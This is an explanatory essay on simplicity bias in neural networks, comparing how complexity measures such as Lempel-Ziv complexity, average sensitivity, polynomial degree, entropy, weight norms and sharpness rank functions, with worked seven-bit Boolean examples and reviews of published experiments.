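# How the choice of complexity measure changes what we conclude about simplicity bias in neural networks

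## What does it mean to say that a trained network is simple?

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a neural network, or of the process that trains it, to produce simple functions when more complicated ones would fit the same data equally well. Researchers use it mainly to explain generalization, which means good performance on examples not used in training. Modern networks often have many more adjustable numbers than training examples, so classical statistics would predict that they memorize those examples and do badly on new ones, yet they often do well. If real-world patterns are mostly simple and networks favor simple functions, that would explain much of this success.

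That explanation depends on the word "simple", which has no agreed meaning. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested more than 40 measures of network complexity. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) remark in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* that the literature uses "several inequivalent notions of simplicity".

### Weights, functions and the map between them

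A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label. The calculation depends on the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training usually uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes a small random batch of training examples, computes which way to shift each weight to reduce the error on that batch, shifts it slightly, and repeats.

A trained network is both a list of weights and the input-output function that those weights compute. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, named the link between them the parameter-function map. It takes θ, a complete setting of the weights, to f_θ, the function that setting computes. Many settings can compute the same function, and some functions are computed by vastly more settings than others.

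Training data alone cannot determine which function a network learns. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, trained networks on functions that map seven input bits to one output bit. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, so each function is a list of 128 output bits, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) such functions. Training on 64 of the inputs fixes 64 outputs and leaves the other 64 free, so 2⁶⁴ functions (about 2 × 10¹⁹) fit the data perfectly. A learner that picked one of these at random would do no better than a coin flip on the untrained inputs. Trained networks can do much better when the target function is simple, so something in the architecture, the random starting weights or the optimizer must make some of these functions more likely than others.

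### When two measures disagree

A complexity measure is a rule C that assigns a number to a trained network or to the function it computes, with lower numbers meaning simpler. A function-space measure takes the function as its argument, so any two networks that compute the same function get the same score. A parameter-space measure takes the weights, so it can give two such networks different scores. Jiang and colleagues also require that a lower score usually go with a smaller generalization gap, which is the difference between performance on the training data and on new data from the same source. They let a measure depend on the optimizer and the training data, but not on held-out validation data. A safer definition leaves out the link with generalization, because whether a given measure predicts the gap is an empirical question.

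A complexity score applies to one trained network and is different from the capacity of the network's architecture. *Model Complexity of Deep Learning* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with the formula ax² + bx + c. Its capacity is quadratic, because no choice of a, b and c produces anything more complicated than a quadratic. But when a = 0 and b = c = 1, the function is the straight line x + 1. Simplicity bias concerns how little of a deep network's enormous capacity the trained network uses.

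Only the order in which C ranks functions matters for comparing them. Any strictly increasing transformation of the scores preserves that order. For example, measuring a program in bytes instead of bits divides every score by eight but leaves the ranking unchanged. Two measures C₁ and C₂ disagree when some pair of functions f and g has C₁(f) < C₁(g) but C₂(f) > C₂(g). If C₁ gives f and g the same score and C₂ separates them, C₁ is coarser on that pair but does not contradict C₂.

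Kendall's τ, a standard statistic, can measure how much two complexity measures disagree. It is the number of pairs in a collection that two rankings order alike, minus the number they order oppositely, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Jiang and colleagues use it to compare a measure with the generalization gap, but it works equally well for comparing two measures with each other. The result depends on the collection. Two measures can have a high τ over thousands of randomly produced functions and still order the particular pair being studied oppositely.

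### The main families of measures

One way to measure description length is Kolmogorov complexity, which for a string is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed language, that outputs it. A very short program can output a million repetitions of "01", but a patternless string of the same length has no program much shorter than the string itself. To apply this measure to a Boolean function, one writes the function's outputs as a string and measures that string's complexity.

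The definition leaves open which language to use. The standard reply is the invariance theorem, which *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) proves in a few lines. Take two general-purpose languages, say LISP and Python. Write an interpreter for LISP in Python, and put it in front of the shortest LISP program for a string x. The result is a Python program for x, so the Python score exceeds the LISP score by at most the length of the interpreter. The argument also runs the other way. Some constant b therefore bounds the difference between the two scores for every string:

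|K_LISP(x) − K_Python(x)| ≤ b

The two languages must therefore agree on the order of any two strings whose scores differ by more than 2b, but they may order closer pairs differently. According to the lecture notes, the constant may be large but stops mattering once strings are long enough. The strings in the experiments above are short. A seven-bit function is a string of 128 bits, and a program that prints it verbatim is only slightly longer than that, while a working interpreter is far longer. At that size, the theorem guarantees almost nothing about the ranking.

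A language can also be deliberately rigged to make a chosen string simple. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to do this by copying an existing language and changing it so that one very short program outputs that string. *Complexity analysis for algorithmically simple strings* applies the point to astronomy. Depending on the reference computer, Kepler's theory can be simpler or more complex than the Copernican model with its added epicycles.

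Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable. If a program could calculate it for every string, another short program could search for the first string with a complexity above a billion bits and print it, which would give that string a description far shorter than a billion bits. Experimenters therefore use stand-ins, most often Lempel-Ziv (LZ) complexity, which counts the distinct patterns that a compression algorithm needs as it reads through a string. In the version that Valle Pérez and colleagues use, a string x of length n scores

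K_LZ(x) = log₂(n) × [N(x) + N(x reversed)] / 2

where N is the number of patterns, and a string of all zeros or all ones scores log₂(n). LZ complexity misses regularities that do not show up as repetition. The digits of π look complex to it, though a short program generates them. It also depends on the order in which one lists the inputs, which is no part of the function itself.

In a related approach, *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) adds the length of the hypothesis to the length of the data when described using that hypothesis. A crude rule gives the shorter total when there is little data, but with more data a complicated rule can shorten the description of the data by more than it lengthens the hypothesis, so the preferred function changes with the size of the data set.

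Average sensitivity measures how easily a function's output changes. It is the number of single-bit flips that change the output, averaged over all inputs. A constant function scores 0. Parity, which reports whether the number of ones is odd or even, has the highest possible score, n for n-bit inputs, because every flip changes its output. Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, extended the idea from bits to sentences by counting how many separate parts of a text could each reverse its label when changed. They prefer sensitivity to Kolmogorov complexity partly because one can estimate it on real data.

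*Degree and frequency.* Coding the two values of each bit as 1 and −1 turns every Boolean function into a polynomial, a weighted sum of products of inputs. Its degree is the highest number of inputs multiplied together in any term. Parity is the single product x₁x₂…xₙ, so its degree is n. Frequency is the counterpart for continuous inputs, such as pixel brightness. A function written as a sum of waves counts as simple if slow waves make up most of it. For functions that output 1 or −1, average sensitivity equals the average number of inputs per term, with each term weighted by its squared coefficient. Degree depends only on the term with the most inputs, however small its coefficient, while average sensitivity takes all the terms into account, so the two measures can disagree. For trained networks, *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) fits a polynomial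 to the network and uses an "effective degree" as the score.

Weight norms and sharpness are complexity measures based on a network's weights. The simplest norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each route from input to output, then adds up the products. Sharpness is how much the training loss, the error score that training reduces, rises when the weights change slightly. Singular learning theory adds the learning coefficient, which is based on the volume of weight settings that perform nearly as well as the best.

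### Three claims that share a name

Even when C is fixed, "simplicity bias" can refer to three different claims: that random weights mostly give simple functions before any training, that training ends at simple functions, or that training learns simple functions first and complicated ones later. Authors often conflate them. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) defines the bias as a tendency to favour simpler hypotheses. It supports this with both networks that come to depend on only a few directions in the input and transformers (the design behind current language models) that learn low-order interactions before higher-order ones.

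For random weights, the object of study is the prior over functions: the probability P(f) that a random draw of weights computes f. Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled a network with seven Boolean inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units, up to ten billion times. They estimated that P(f) spans 39 orders of magnitude, and every function that came up often had low LZ complexity. This fits a general bound that Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived for many kinds of map:

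P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) is an approximate Kolmogorov complexity, and the constants a and b depend on the map and on the choice of K but not on f. This b is unrelated to the interpreter. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) points out that the bound implies any bias should be towards simplicity, but does not explain why networks are biased at all. In separate work on sensitivity, Hahn and colleagues found that randomly initialized LSTMs, an older design for processing sequences, compute functions that are less sensitive than randomly chosen Boolean functions.

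Random weights can make each simple function far likelier than the average function and still mostly produce complex functions. Mingard and colleagues showed this by varying the spread of the random starting weights in a ten-layer network. At a standard deviation of 8, they estimated that each of the simplest functions was about 10²⁵ times likelier than the average function. Yet random draws mostly came out complex, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, and there were enough complex functions to outweigh the bias towards each simple one. Training also typically ended at functions more complex than the target. At a standard deviation of 1, the probability of each function fell roughly as 2^(−K), which cancels the growth in their number, so random draws were spread almost evenly across levels of complexity. These draws were not mostly simple, but they were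 simple far more often than a uniform choice among functions would make them. At this spread, training typically settled on functions simpler than the target.

The properties of networks with random weights also need not persist after training. Das and colleagues trained an image classifier from starting weights of different sizes. Under SGD with a low learning rate (small steps), every version fitted more than 99.5% of the training data, but accuracy on new images ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest. With Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, the spread shrank to 4.3 percentage points, and a well-tuned SGD recipe removed it. They measured accuracy, not complexity, so we can't infer how simple the final functions were. But the result does mean that we can't predict the outcome of training from the prior without knowing how the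 network was trained.

Learning simple patterns first is also different from ending with a simple function. When data mix structure with noise, networks tend to learn the structured patterns before they memorize the noise, as Das and colleagues recount. But large networks can fit randomly assigned image labels, and any function that fits many such labels has a long description.

### Why the measure has to be named

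The claim that "networks prefer simple functions" is neither true nor false until we specify a complexity measure C. For the claim to explain anything, C must also be defined independently of the behaviour it is meant to explain. Suppose a process selects each function f with probability Q(f), and we define C(f) = −log₂ Q(f). Unless the process chooses uniformly, it favours functions with low C by definition. If any C were allowed, the claim would therefore be true of every non-uniform process and would explain nothing about neural networks.

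Reasonable complexity measures often agree, but their differences can matter. Valle Pérez and colleagues repeated their test with the size of the smallest Boolean expression for each function and with two measures based on sensitivity, and likely functions scored low on those as well. They take this as a sign that the result is robust, and it does make it unlikely that the pattern is an artefact of LZ complexity. Entropy, however, depends only on the proportion of ones in a string of bits, so it is at its maximum for 10101010…, which has low LZ complexity. When they held the entropy of the target function at its maximum, networks still made more errors on targets with higher LZ complexity, so entropy does not capture everything about a target that affects learning. They left open which measure best captures the regularities of the real world. All of these correlations also come from functions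 that small random networks happen to produce, so they are weak evidence about how the measures would rank two particular functions that a much larger network might learn.

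## Which functions do the measures rank differently?

The measures rank four familiar functions of seven input bits differently. The dictator function, the simplest to describe, outputs the value of one chosen bit regardless of the other six. AND outputs 1 only when all seven bits are 1. Majority outputs 1 when at least four bits are 1, and parity outputs 1 when the number of ones is odd.

| Function | Average sensitivity | Degree | Terms in shortest OR-of-ANDs formula | Output entropy (bits) |
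|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 14/128 ≈ 0.11 | 7 | 1 | ≈ 0.07 |
| Majority | 280/128 ≈ 2.19 | 7 | 35 | 1 |
| Parity | 7 | 7 | 64 | 1 |

An OR-of-ANDs formula joins several terms with OR, and each term requires particular values for some of the input variables. Output entropy measures how evenly a function divides the possible inputs between its two outputs. If the function outputs 1 on a fraction p of the inputs, its entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 0 for a constant function and 1 bit for an even split.

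### Deriving the numbers

The single-bit function has an average sensitivity of 1, because exactly one flip changes the output at every input. For AND, all seven flips change the output at the all-ones input, and one flip does at each of the seven inputs with a single 0, so the average is 14/128. Majority changes only when the number of ones moves between three and four. There are 35 inputs with three ones and 35 with four, and four flips change the output at each, so the average is 280/128. For parity, every flip changes the output, so the average is 7.

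*Degree.* With bits written as 0 and 1, the single-bit function is x₁, which has degree 1, and AND is the product x₁x₂…x₇, which has degree 7. Recoding the bits as −1 and 1 does not change the degree. In that coding, parity is the product of all seven inputs, up to sign, so its degree is 7. Majority also has degree 7, because its coefficient on the seven-way product is not zero. That coefficient is the average, over all 128 inputs, of the output times the product of the inputs. The inputs with four or more ones contribute 35 − 21 + 7 − 1 = 20 to the sum, up to sign, and the other half contribute 20 more with the same sign, so the coefficient has size 40/128.

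Formula length, counted in terms, is 1 for the single bit and for AND, 35 for majority, and 64 for parity. Majority needs a separate term for each of the 35 inputs with exactly four ones. If one term accepted two of these inputs, it could not mention any bit on which they differ, so it would also accept the input whose ones are only those that the two share. That input has at most three ones, and majority should reject it. Thirty-five terms of the form "these four bits are all 1" are enough. Parity needs a separate term for each of the 64 inputs it accepts, because changing any one bit of an accepted input gives an input that must be rejected, so no term can leave out a bit.

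*Entropy.* Three of the functions output 1 on exactly half the inputs, so each has an entropy of 1 bit. AND outputs 1 on only one input in 128, so its entropy is about 0.07 bits (0.055 + 0.011).

### How the order changes

The four columns give conflicting rankings for one pair, AND and the single bit. Average sensitivity and entropy rank AND as simpler, degree ranks the single bit as simpler, and formula length ties them. The rankings conflict because AND is nearly constant. Written as a polynomial with outputs of −1 and 1, it has a constant term of size 63/64, and each of its other 127 coefficients has size 1/64. Its degree is 7 because the product of all seven inputs has a nonzero coefficient, but a coefficient that small barely affects average sensitivity.

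On the other five pairs, either the columns agree or one of them has a tie. Ties still matter, because a measure that gives two functions the same value doesn't rank either as simpler. Kendall's τ, counting ties as neither agreement nor disagreement, is 5/6 between average sensitivity and formula length, 1/6 between average sensitivity and degree, and −1/6 between entropy and degree.

Parity has the highest score, alone or tied, in every column, yet a very short program computes it. To print its 128 outputs with the inputs in numerical order, the program starts with 0 and then, seven times, appends a copy of the string so far with every bit flipped. A Python program can also count the ones in each input and take the remainder after dividing by 2. Replacing the remainder with a test of whether the count exceeds 3 gives a program for majority of almost the same length. All four functions therefore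 have Kolmogorov complexity near the bottom of the scale, and their order depends on details of the programming language.

LZ complexity, the usual stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, captures only part of parity's regularity. On the same strings, it gives 17.5 for AND, 21 for a copy of the last bit, 70 for majority and 91 for parity. Parity's score is about half of 179, the highest that Mingard and colleagues saw among 10⁸ random strings of this length. LZ also gives 28 for a copy of the second-to-last bit, although this function differs from a copy of the last bit only in how the inputs are numbered.

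### Agreement across random networks

The measures agree more in experiments on random networks. Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled 10⁸ random weight settings of a seven-input network and plotted five complexity measures of the resulting functions against one another. Three were LZ complexity, entropy and the number of operations in a minimized Boolean formula. The fourth, generalization complexity, adds the share of single-bit flips that change the output to the share of two-bit flips that do. The fifth, the critical sample ratio, is the fraction of inputs where at least one single-bit flip changes the output. All five measures correlated with one another, though they differed in which regularities they detected.

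The correlation is real but can be loose, as the table's functions show. Flipping the copied bit always changes the output of the single-bit function, so its critical sample ratio is 1, the maximum and the same as parity's. For majority the ratio is 70/128, or about 0.55. The critical sample ratio therefore ranks majority as simpler than a copy of one bit, which none of the table's four columns does. Flipping two bits never changes parity, so the double-flip part of its generalization complexity is 0, the same as for a constant function.

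The measures agree in more than one kind of network. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) sampled 200,000 random transformers and LSTMs with seven-bit inputs and compared average sensitivity, formula size, entropy and the critical sample ratio. Sensitivity correlated substantially with the other three. Closely related measures can agree very well. On seven-bit functions, Hahn and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between average sensitivity and a variant that flips groups of bits together.

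Some of these correlations hold in only one direction. Bhattamishra and colleagues note that high sensitivity always brings high entropy, but a function with maximum entropy can have low sensitivity, as the single-bit function does. Every flip that changes the output connects an input where the function is 1 to one where it is 0. If the function is 1 on only a small fraction p of the n-bit inputs, there are too few of these connections for high sensitivity, and the average cannot exceed 2np. AND reaches this limit, since 2 × 7/128 = 14/128. A function with an even split has no constant term in its polynomial, so every term contains at least one input. Its average sensitivity is therefore at least 1, which is the value for the single-bit function. A function with maximum entropy can thus have an average sensitivity anywhere from 1 to 7.

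There is also less evidence beyond Boolean functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled a four-layer convolutional network (a design for images) on 1,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard data set, and found that probable labelings had a low critical sample ratio, but this experiment used only that measure. Mingard and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no comparison of complexity measures on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They too used the critical sample ratio for images, because the complexity of functions on images is hard to calculate directly.

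### What the probability bound leaves open

In the probability bound that Valle Pérez and colleagues use with several of these measures,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

the constants a and b take new values for each measure. Refitting is reasonable, since an entropy between 0 and 1 and an LZ score between 7 and 179 need different scales. But it means that success with two measures does not show that they rank functions alike. Taking logarithms turns the bound into a ceiling on complexity:

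K(f) ≤ (b − log₂ P(f)) / a

A function that turns up about once in 10⁸ draws has −log₂ P(f) of about 27, so every measure that satisfies the bound must give it a score below (b + 27)/a. All such measures must therefore rate common functions as fairly simple. This limit rises as P(f) shrinks, and for very rare functions it rules out almost nothing. One measure can then score a rare function low and another score it high while both satisfy the bound.

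### Bias among functions with equal entropy

Entropy is the crudest measure here, and it is also the one with the cleanest theorem. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* concerns the perceptron, a network without hidden layers that multiplies each input by a weight and outputs 1 if the sum is above zero. Let T be the number of inputs on which the perceptron outputs 1. If the distribution of the weights is symmetric about zero in every coordinate, then

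P(T = t) = 2⁻ⁿ for every t from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1

To see why, choose the sizes of the n weights first and their signs afterwards. There are 2ⁿ equally likely patterns of signs, and the heart of the proof is that each one gives a different value of T. Every value of T is therefore equally likely. (The result assumes inputs coded as 0 and 1; with −1 and 1, the same perceptron always splits the inputs evenly.)

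This uniform spread favors individual functions with low entropy. With seven inputs, t = 0 has probability 1/128, all of it on one constant function. The value t = 1 has the same probability, but seven functions share it, so each has probability 1/896. Far more functions share the 1/128 for t = 64, so their average probability is much lower. A uniform draw from all Boolean functions would almost always give T close to 64.

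Entropy does not account for the whole bias. Among the functions that a seven-input perceptron can produce with t = 64, the seven most probable were the seven single-bit functions. All functions in this class have the same entropy, so entropy cannot explain their higher probability. LZ complexity partly distinguishes functions of equal entropy, as those with lower LZ scores tended to be more probable.

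One can calculate the size of this extra bias for five inputs and weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The network copies the last bit only if the last weight is positive, the other four are negative, and the last outweighs the others combined. The probability of this is 2⁻⁵/5!, or 1 in 3,840. The researchers found 370 functions in the evenly split class, so the average member has probability 2⁻⁵/370, and the single-bit function is about three times as likely. With weights drawn from a bell curve, it is about ten times as likely. The bias within a class thus depends on the shape of the weight distribution as well as its symmetry, unlike the bias towards low entropy, which depends only on the symmetry.

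We can also use the same perceptron to compare the two functions that the table's measures rank differently, AND and a copy of the last bit. The perceptron cannot compute AND on five inputs, but it can compute AND with four of the inputs reversed, which outputs 1 only for a single input such as 10000. Reversing inputs changes none of the table's four scores. By symmetry, each of the five such functions has a probability of 2⁻⁵/5, or 1 in 160, which makes it 24 times as likely as a copy of the last bit. This network's prior therefore agrees with the ranking by entropy and average sensitivity, and disagrees with the ranking by degree. This result comes from one very small network, so it doesn't establish that degree is a worse measure elsewhere.

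### Simple functions that random networks rarely produce

The bound on P(f) is only an upper limit, so it allows a function to be both simple and improbable. Mingard and colleagues found an example with five inputs. The output string 1001 repeated eight times has low LZ complexity, but the function did not appear in 10⁸ random networks. They compared it with 0011 repeated eight times, another simple target.

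The function with string 0011… copies the second-to-last input bit, while the one with string 1001… outputs 1 when the last two bits are equal, which is two-bit parity with the output flipped. The two strings are the same repeating cycle started at different points. Each breaks into four patterns, so both have an LZ score of 20, and both have an entropy of 1 bit. Average sensitivity, degree and formula length are each 1 for copying a bit and 2 for testing equality. The higher scores for equality are consistent with its absence but do not fully explain it, because a typical five-bit function has an even higher average sensitivity of 2.5.

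Why can such functions exist, and why do they not spoil the general pattern? Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2019), in *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, answered by looking at the complexity of the weights as well as that of the function. Suppose that a string p of n bits records all the weights. One way to describe p is to name the function x that it computes, which takes K(x) bits, and then to give p's position in a list of all the weight settings that compute x. That list has P(x) × 2ⁿ entries, so the position takes n + log₂ P(x) bits. Up to a constant, then,

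K(p) ≤ K(x) + n + log₂ P(x)

and rearranging gives a lower limit on the probability:

P(x) ≥ 2^(−K(x) − [n − K(p)])

The quantity in square brackets is how many bits the weights can be compressed by. Typical random weights are incompressible, so this quantity is close to zero for them, and any function they compute has a probability near the upper bound. A function can fall Δ bits below that bound only if every weight setting that produces it can be compressed by at least about Δ bits. Only about one string in 2^Δ compresses that far, so all the functions at least Δ bits below the bound have a combined probability of at most 2^(−Δ + 1), up to a constant factor. For Δ = 10, that is roughly one draw in 500, however many functions there are.

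Dingle and colleagues tested this limit on eight systems, including the network with two hidden layers that Valle Pérez and colleagues had studied, and the combined probabilities fell off roughly as predicted. Their clearest example is short RNA molecules, whose sequence determines the shape they fold into. Two symmetric shapes for molecules of 15 units both had a complexity score of 21.4, but random sequences folded into one about 560 times as often as the other. The rarer shape needs several isolated bonds, which are physically hard to form, and only highly ordered sequences produce it.

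They also compare two seven-input functions for the perceptron, but the example fails because a perceptron can compute neither. The first function outputs 1 only at 1000000 and 0100000, and the second only at 1000000 and 0111111. They claim that the two functions are similarly complex and that the second is much less probable, because 0111111 overlaps with many other inputs and its output should tend to match theirs. Both functions actually have probability zero, because computing either would require computing XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1 and which a perceptron cannot compute. The first function reduces to XOR when the last five bits are set to 0, and the second does when the last six bits are set equal to one another. The argument about overlapping inputs may still hold for networks with hidden layers, which can compute both functions, and the general theorem does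 not rely on the example.

### Why the measures agree overall and part on structured functions

A correlation between two complexity measures over randomly sampled networks mostly reflects the difference between nearly constant functions and random-looking ones. Nearly constant functions have low entropy, few sensitive inputs, short formulas and repetitive output strings, so they score low on most measures. Random-looking functions score high on most measures, and their scores are close together. For example, the average sensitivity of a uniformly chosen Boolean function of seven bits has a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of only about 0.17. A sample that spans both extremes will therefore show strong correlations between almost any two sensible measures.

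Structured functions do not lie along that line. Parity, with a one-line program, is vastly simpler than a random function by program length. But it is more complex by sensitivity, because its average sensitivity of 7 is about 21 standard deviations above the mean for random functions. The equality test has the same entropy as a random function but the same LZ score as a function that copies one input bit.

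Such functions are too few to affect a correlation. Only 2⁸ = 256 functions of seven bits depend solely on how many ones the input contains, as AND, majority and parity do. Another 224 depend on only one or two of the inputs, including every single-bit function and every equality test. Together these are fewer than 500 of the 3 × 10³⁸ functions. A random network may produce the simplest of them often, but by the theorem on compressible weights, the total share of the simple, improbable ones is small.

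Researchers nevertheless ask most often about this structured minority of functions. A rule that someone can state in a sentence, such as "output 1 if the last two bits match", has a short description, so the rules people can name come disproportionately from that minority.

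## Should simplicity be read from the weights or from the function?

The measures compared so far score a function by its outputs, whatever network computes it. Norms and sharpness score the weights instead, and a network with only two weights shows what can go wrong. Suppose that it computes

f(x) = a · ReLU(bx)

where ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. With (a, b) = (1, 1), the network outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. With (a, b) = (100, 0.01) it does exactly the same, because the two factors cancel. Yet the squared weight norm, a² + b², rises from 2 to about 10,000.

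The same rescaling works in any ReLU network, because ReLU(αz) = α · ReLU(z) for every positive α. If we multiply a hidden unit's incoming weights and its bias (the constant that the unit adds) by α, then divide its outgoing weights by α, the function stays the same. The norm of the weights can therefore grow without limit without changing the function. This rescaling doesn't change the path norm, which is why a²b² = 1 in both of the networks above, but small changes in training can reverse the order in which the path norm ranks trained networks.

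### Sharpness has the same problem

Suppose the only training example is x = 1 with target 1, and the loss is ½(ab − 1)². Both networks fit it perfectly. If b increases by 0.01, the first network outputs 1.01, for a loss of 0.00005, while the second outputs 2, for a loss of 0.5. A common measure of sharpness is the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight. Here the trace is a² + b², so it rises from 2 for the first network to about 10,000 for the second, just as the norm does.

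Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) turned this observation into a general argument in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, at any minimum of the loss where the Hessian is not zero, rescaling can make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue (the curvature in the steepest direction) arbitrarily large. The same problem arises if sharpness is defined as the worst loss within a fixed distance ε of the weights. Shrinking the first layer until its norm is ε brings into that neighborhood a network whose first layer is all zeros and whose output is constant. So whenever one minimum generalizes better than another, there is a third that generalizes as well as the better one and is sharper than both.

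Flatness can also mean the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays nearly constant. Dinh and colleagues proved that this volume is infinite for every minimum of such a network with nonzero layers, so all of them tie. (The learning coefficient depends on how fast volume shrinks, not on its size, and rescaling does not affect it.)

None of this shows that training ends at badly scaled weights. Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that, among the minima that standard training finds, those that generalize well tended to be flatter. Their argument shows that flatness, so defined, cannot be what makes a function generalize, but it may still correlate with generalization among the networks people train.

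### Measuring sharpness in proportion to the weights

An obvious repair is to perturb each weight in proportion to its own size. Raising b by 1% changes the output to 1.01 in both of the networks above. Adaptive sharpness builds on this idea by averaging the rise in loss over random perturbations:

S(w) = average of L(w + δ) − L(w)

where L is the training loss and each δᵢ comes from a bell curve with standard deviation ρ|wᵢ|. A worst-case version takes the largest rise instead of the average. For small ρ, the average version multiplies each second derivative by the square of its weight before adding them up, which gives a²b² + b²a² = 2 for both networks. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, showed that no rescaling of individual weights that preserves the function can change adaptive sharpness. This covers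 the main symmetries of ResNets, a common design for images, and of vision transformers.

Adaptive sharpness still has a problem in classifiers, which turn numerical scores into labels. Once a classifier labels every training example correctly, multiplying all its scores by 10 keeps the labels the same but pushes both the loss and the adaptive sharpness towards zero. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also tested a version that first normalizes the scores. The multiplication changes the function if "the function" means the scores, but not if it means the labels.

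Rescaling the weights is only one way to describe the same network with different numbers. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes a measure that is invariant under rescaling but not under nonlinear changes of coordinates, and treats invariance as necessary but not sufficient for predicting generalization. The measure in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) is in theory invariant under all smooth changes of coordinates, but the estimate used in the experiments still shifts when the weights are rescaled, although much less than ordinary sharpness does.

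Adaptive sharpness predicted test error poorly in Andriushchenko and colleagues' experiments on modern networks. Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, test error ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, but the correlation between sharpness and error was close to zero or negative. Among 72 versions of CLIP, an image model trained on a much larger data set, flatter networks did consistently worse on unusual kinds of images, such as sketches. For 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seeds, the rank correlation never exceeded 0.04, even on a test where error ranged from 45% to 95%.

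The learning rate partly explains why flatness can go with better generalization in one setting and worse in another. Higher learning rates tended to produce flatter networks. They often help a ResNet trained from random weights, but in fine-tuning they can damage useful features the network already has. On CIFAR-10, sharpness predicted test error among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation (random alterations of the training images), but not across groups with different augmentation.

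Requiring invariance to rescaling also doesn't single out one measure. Andriushchenko and colleagues considered a network that multiplies each input by βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, a product of two weights, and adds up the results. The βᵢ determine its function. Under simplifying assumptions about the data, one rescaling-invariant sharpness equals the sum of the |βᵢ|, and another equals the largest |βᵢ|. A network with β = (3, 0, 0, 0) scores 3 on both, while one with β = (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 4 on the first and 1 on the second. Both measures depend only on the function, but they rank these two functions in opposite orders. The first suits tasks where few inputs matter, and the second suits tasks where many do.

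Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, similarly found that the link between flatness and generalization depends on the setting in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. In some settings, flatness provably implies generalization. In others, some of the flattest networks generalize badly, and algorithms that minimize sharpness may or may not find networks that generalize well. When they do, something other than flatness must be responsible.

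*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported a more favorable result. The study combined adaptive sharpness with a second measure, looked only at pairs of networks where one scored lower on both, and counted how often that network had the larger generalization gap. For ResNets without batch normalization (a step that standardizes signals inside the network), this happened 49.5% of the time when sharpness under tiny perturbations was combined with the weight norm, which is about the rate expected by chance. Perturbing each weight by about half its size cut the rate to 3.4%.

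The weight norm did worse when Cheng and colleagues pooled four architectures. Paired with the same large-scale sharpness, it was wrong 29.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for a "function norm", the overall size of the network's scores on a reference data set. But the function norm was wrong 31.3% of the time for one type of wide ResNet.

These figures contradict the earlier failures less directly than they seem to. Cheng and colleagues excluded every pair on which sharpness and the second measure disagreed. They also measured the gap in loss, whereas Andriushchenko and colleagues mainly looked at errors. Loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, so larger scores can widen the gap without changing any predicted label. This effect may explain some of the function norm's success.

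### Why the weights still matter

Training changes the weights, so two networks that compute the same function can respond very differently to the same training step. Suppose the target in the two-weight example changes from 1 to 2, and we take one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1. The weights (1, 1) become (1.1, 1.1), and the output goes from 1 to 1.21. The weights (100, 0.01) become about (100, 10.01), and the output goes from 1 to about 1,001. No function-space measure could predict this difference, because the two networks computed the same function before the step.

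In some simple models, we can also work out which weights gradient descent selects and describe the selection in terms of norms. Suppose a model has one training example, on which it outputs w₁ + 2w₂, and the target is 5. Infinitely many weight pairs fit, including (5, 0) and (1, 2). Every step of gradient descent moves the weights along the direction (1, 2), so training from (0, 0) ends at (1, 2), the fit with the smallest norm. Training from (2, −1) also starts with an output of 0 on that example, but it ends at (3, 1), which has twice the squared norm.

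The starting point matters in the two-weight ReLU network as well. With very small steps, gradient descent keeps a² − b² constant, because a² and b² always change by the same amount. Small, equal starting weights therefore lead to (1, 1), the fit with the lowest norm. A start at (100, 0.001) leads to roughly (100, 0.01), and nothing in the loss corrects the imbalance. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step, does correct it, because when ab = 1 the sum a² + b² is smallest at a = b. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is why the weight norm can work well for networks trained by SGD with weight decay, even though rescaling can change it arbitrarily.

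They also point out that penalizing the norm during training can improve a network. This does not imply that, across many trained networks, those with smaller norms generalize better.

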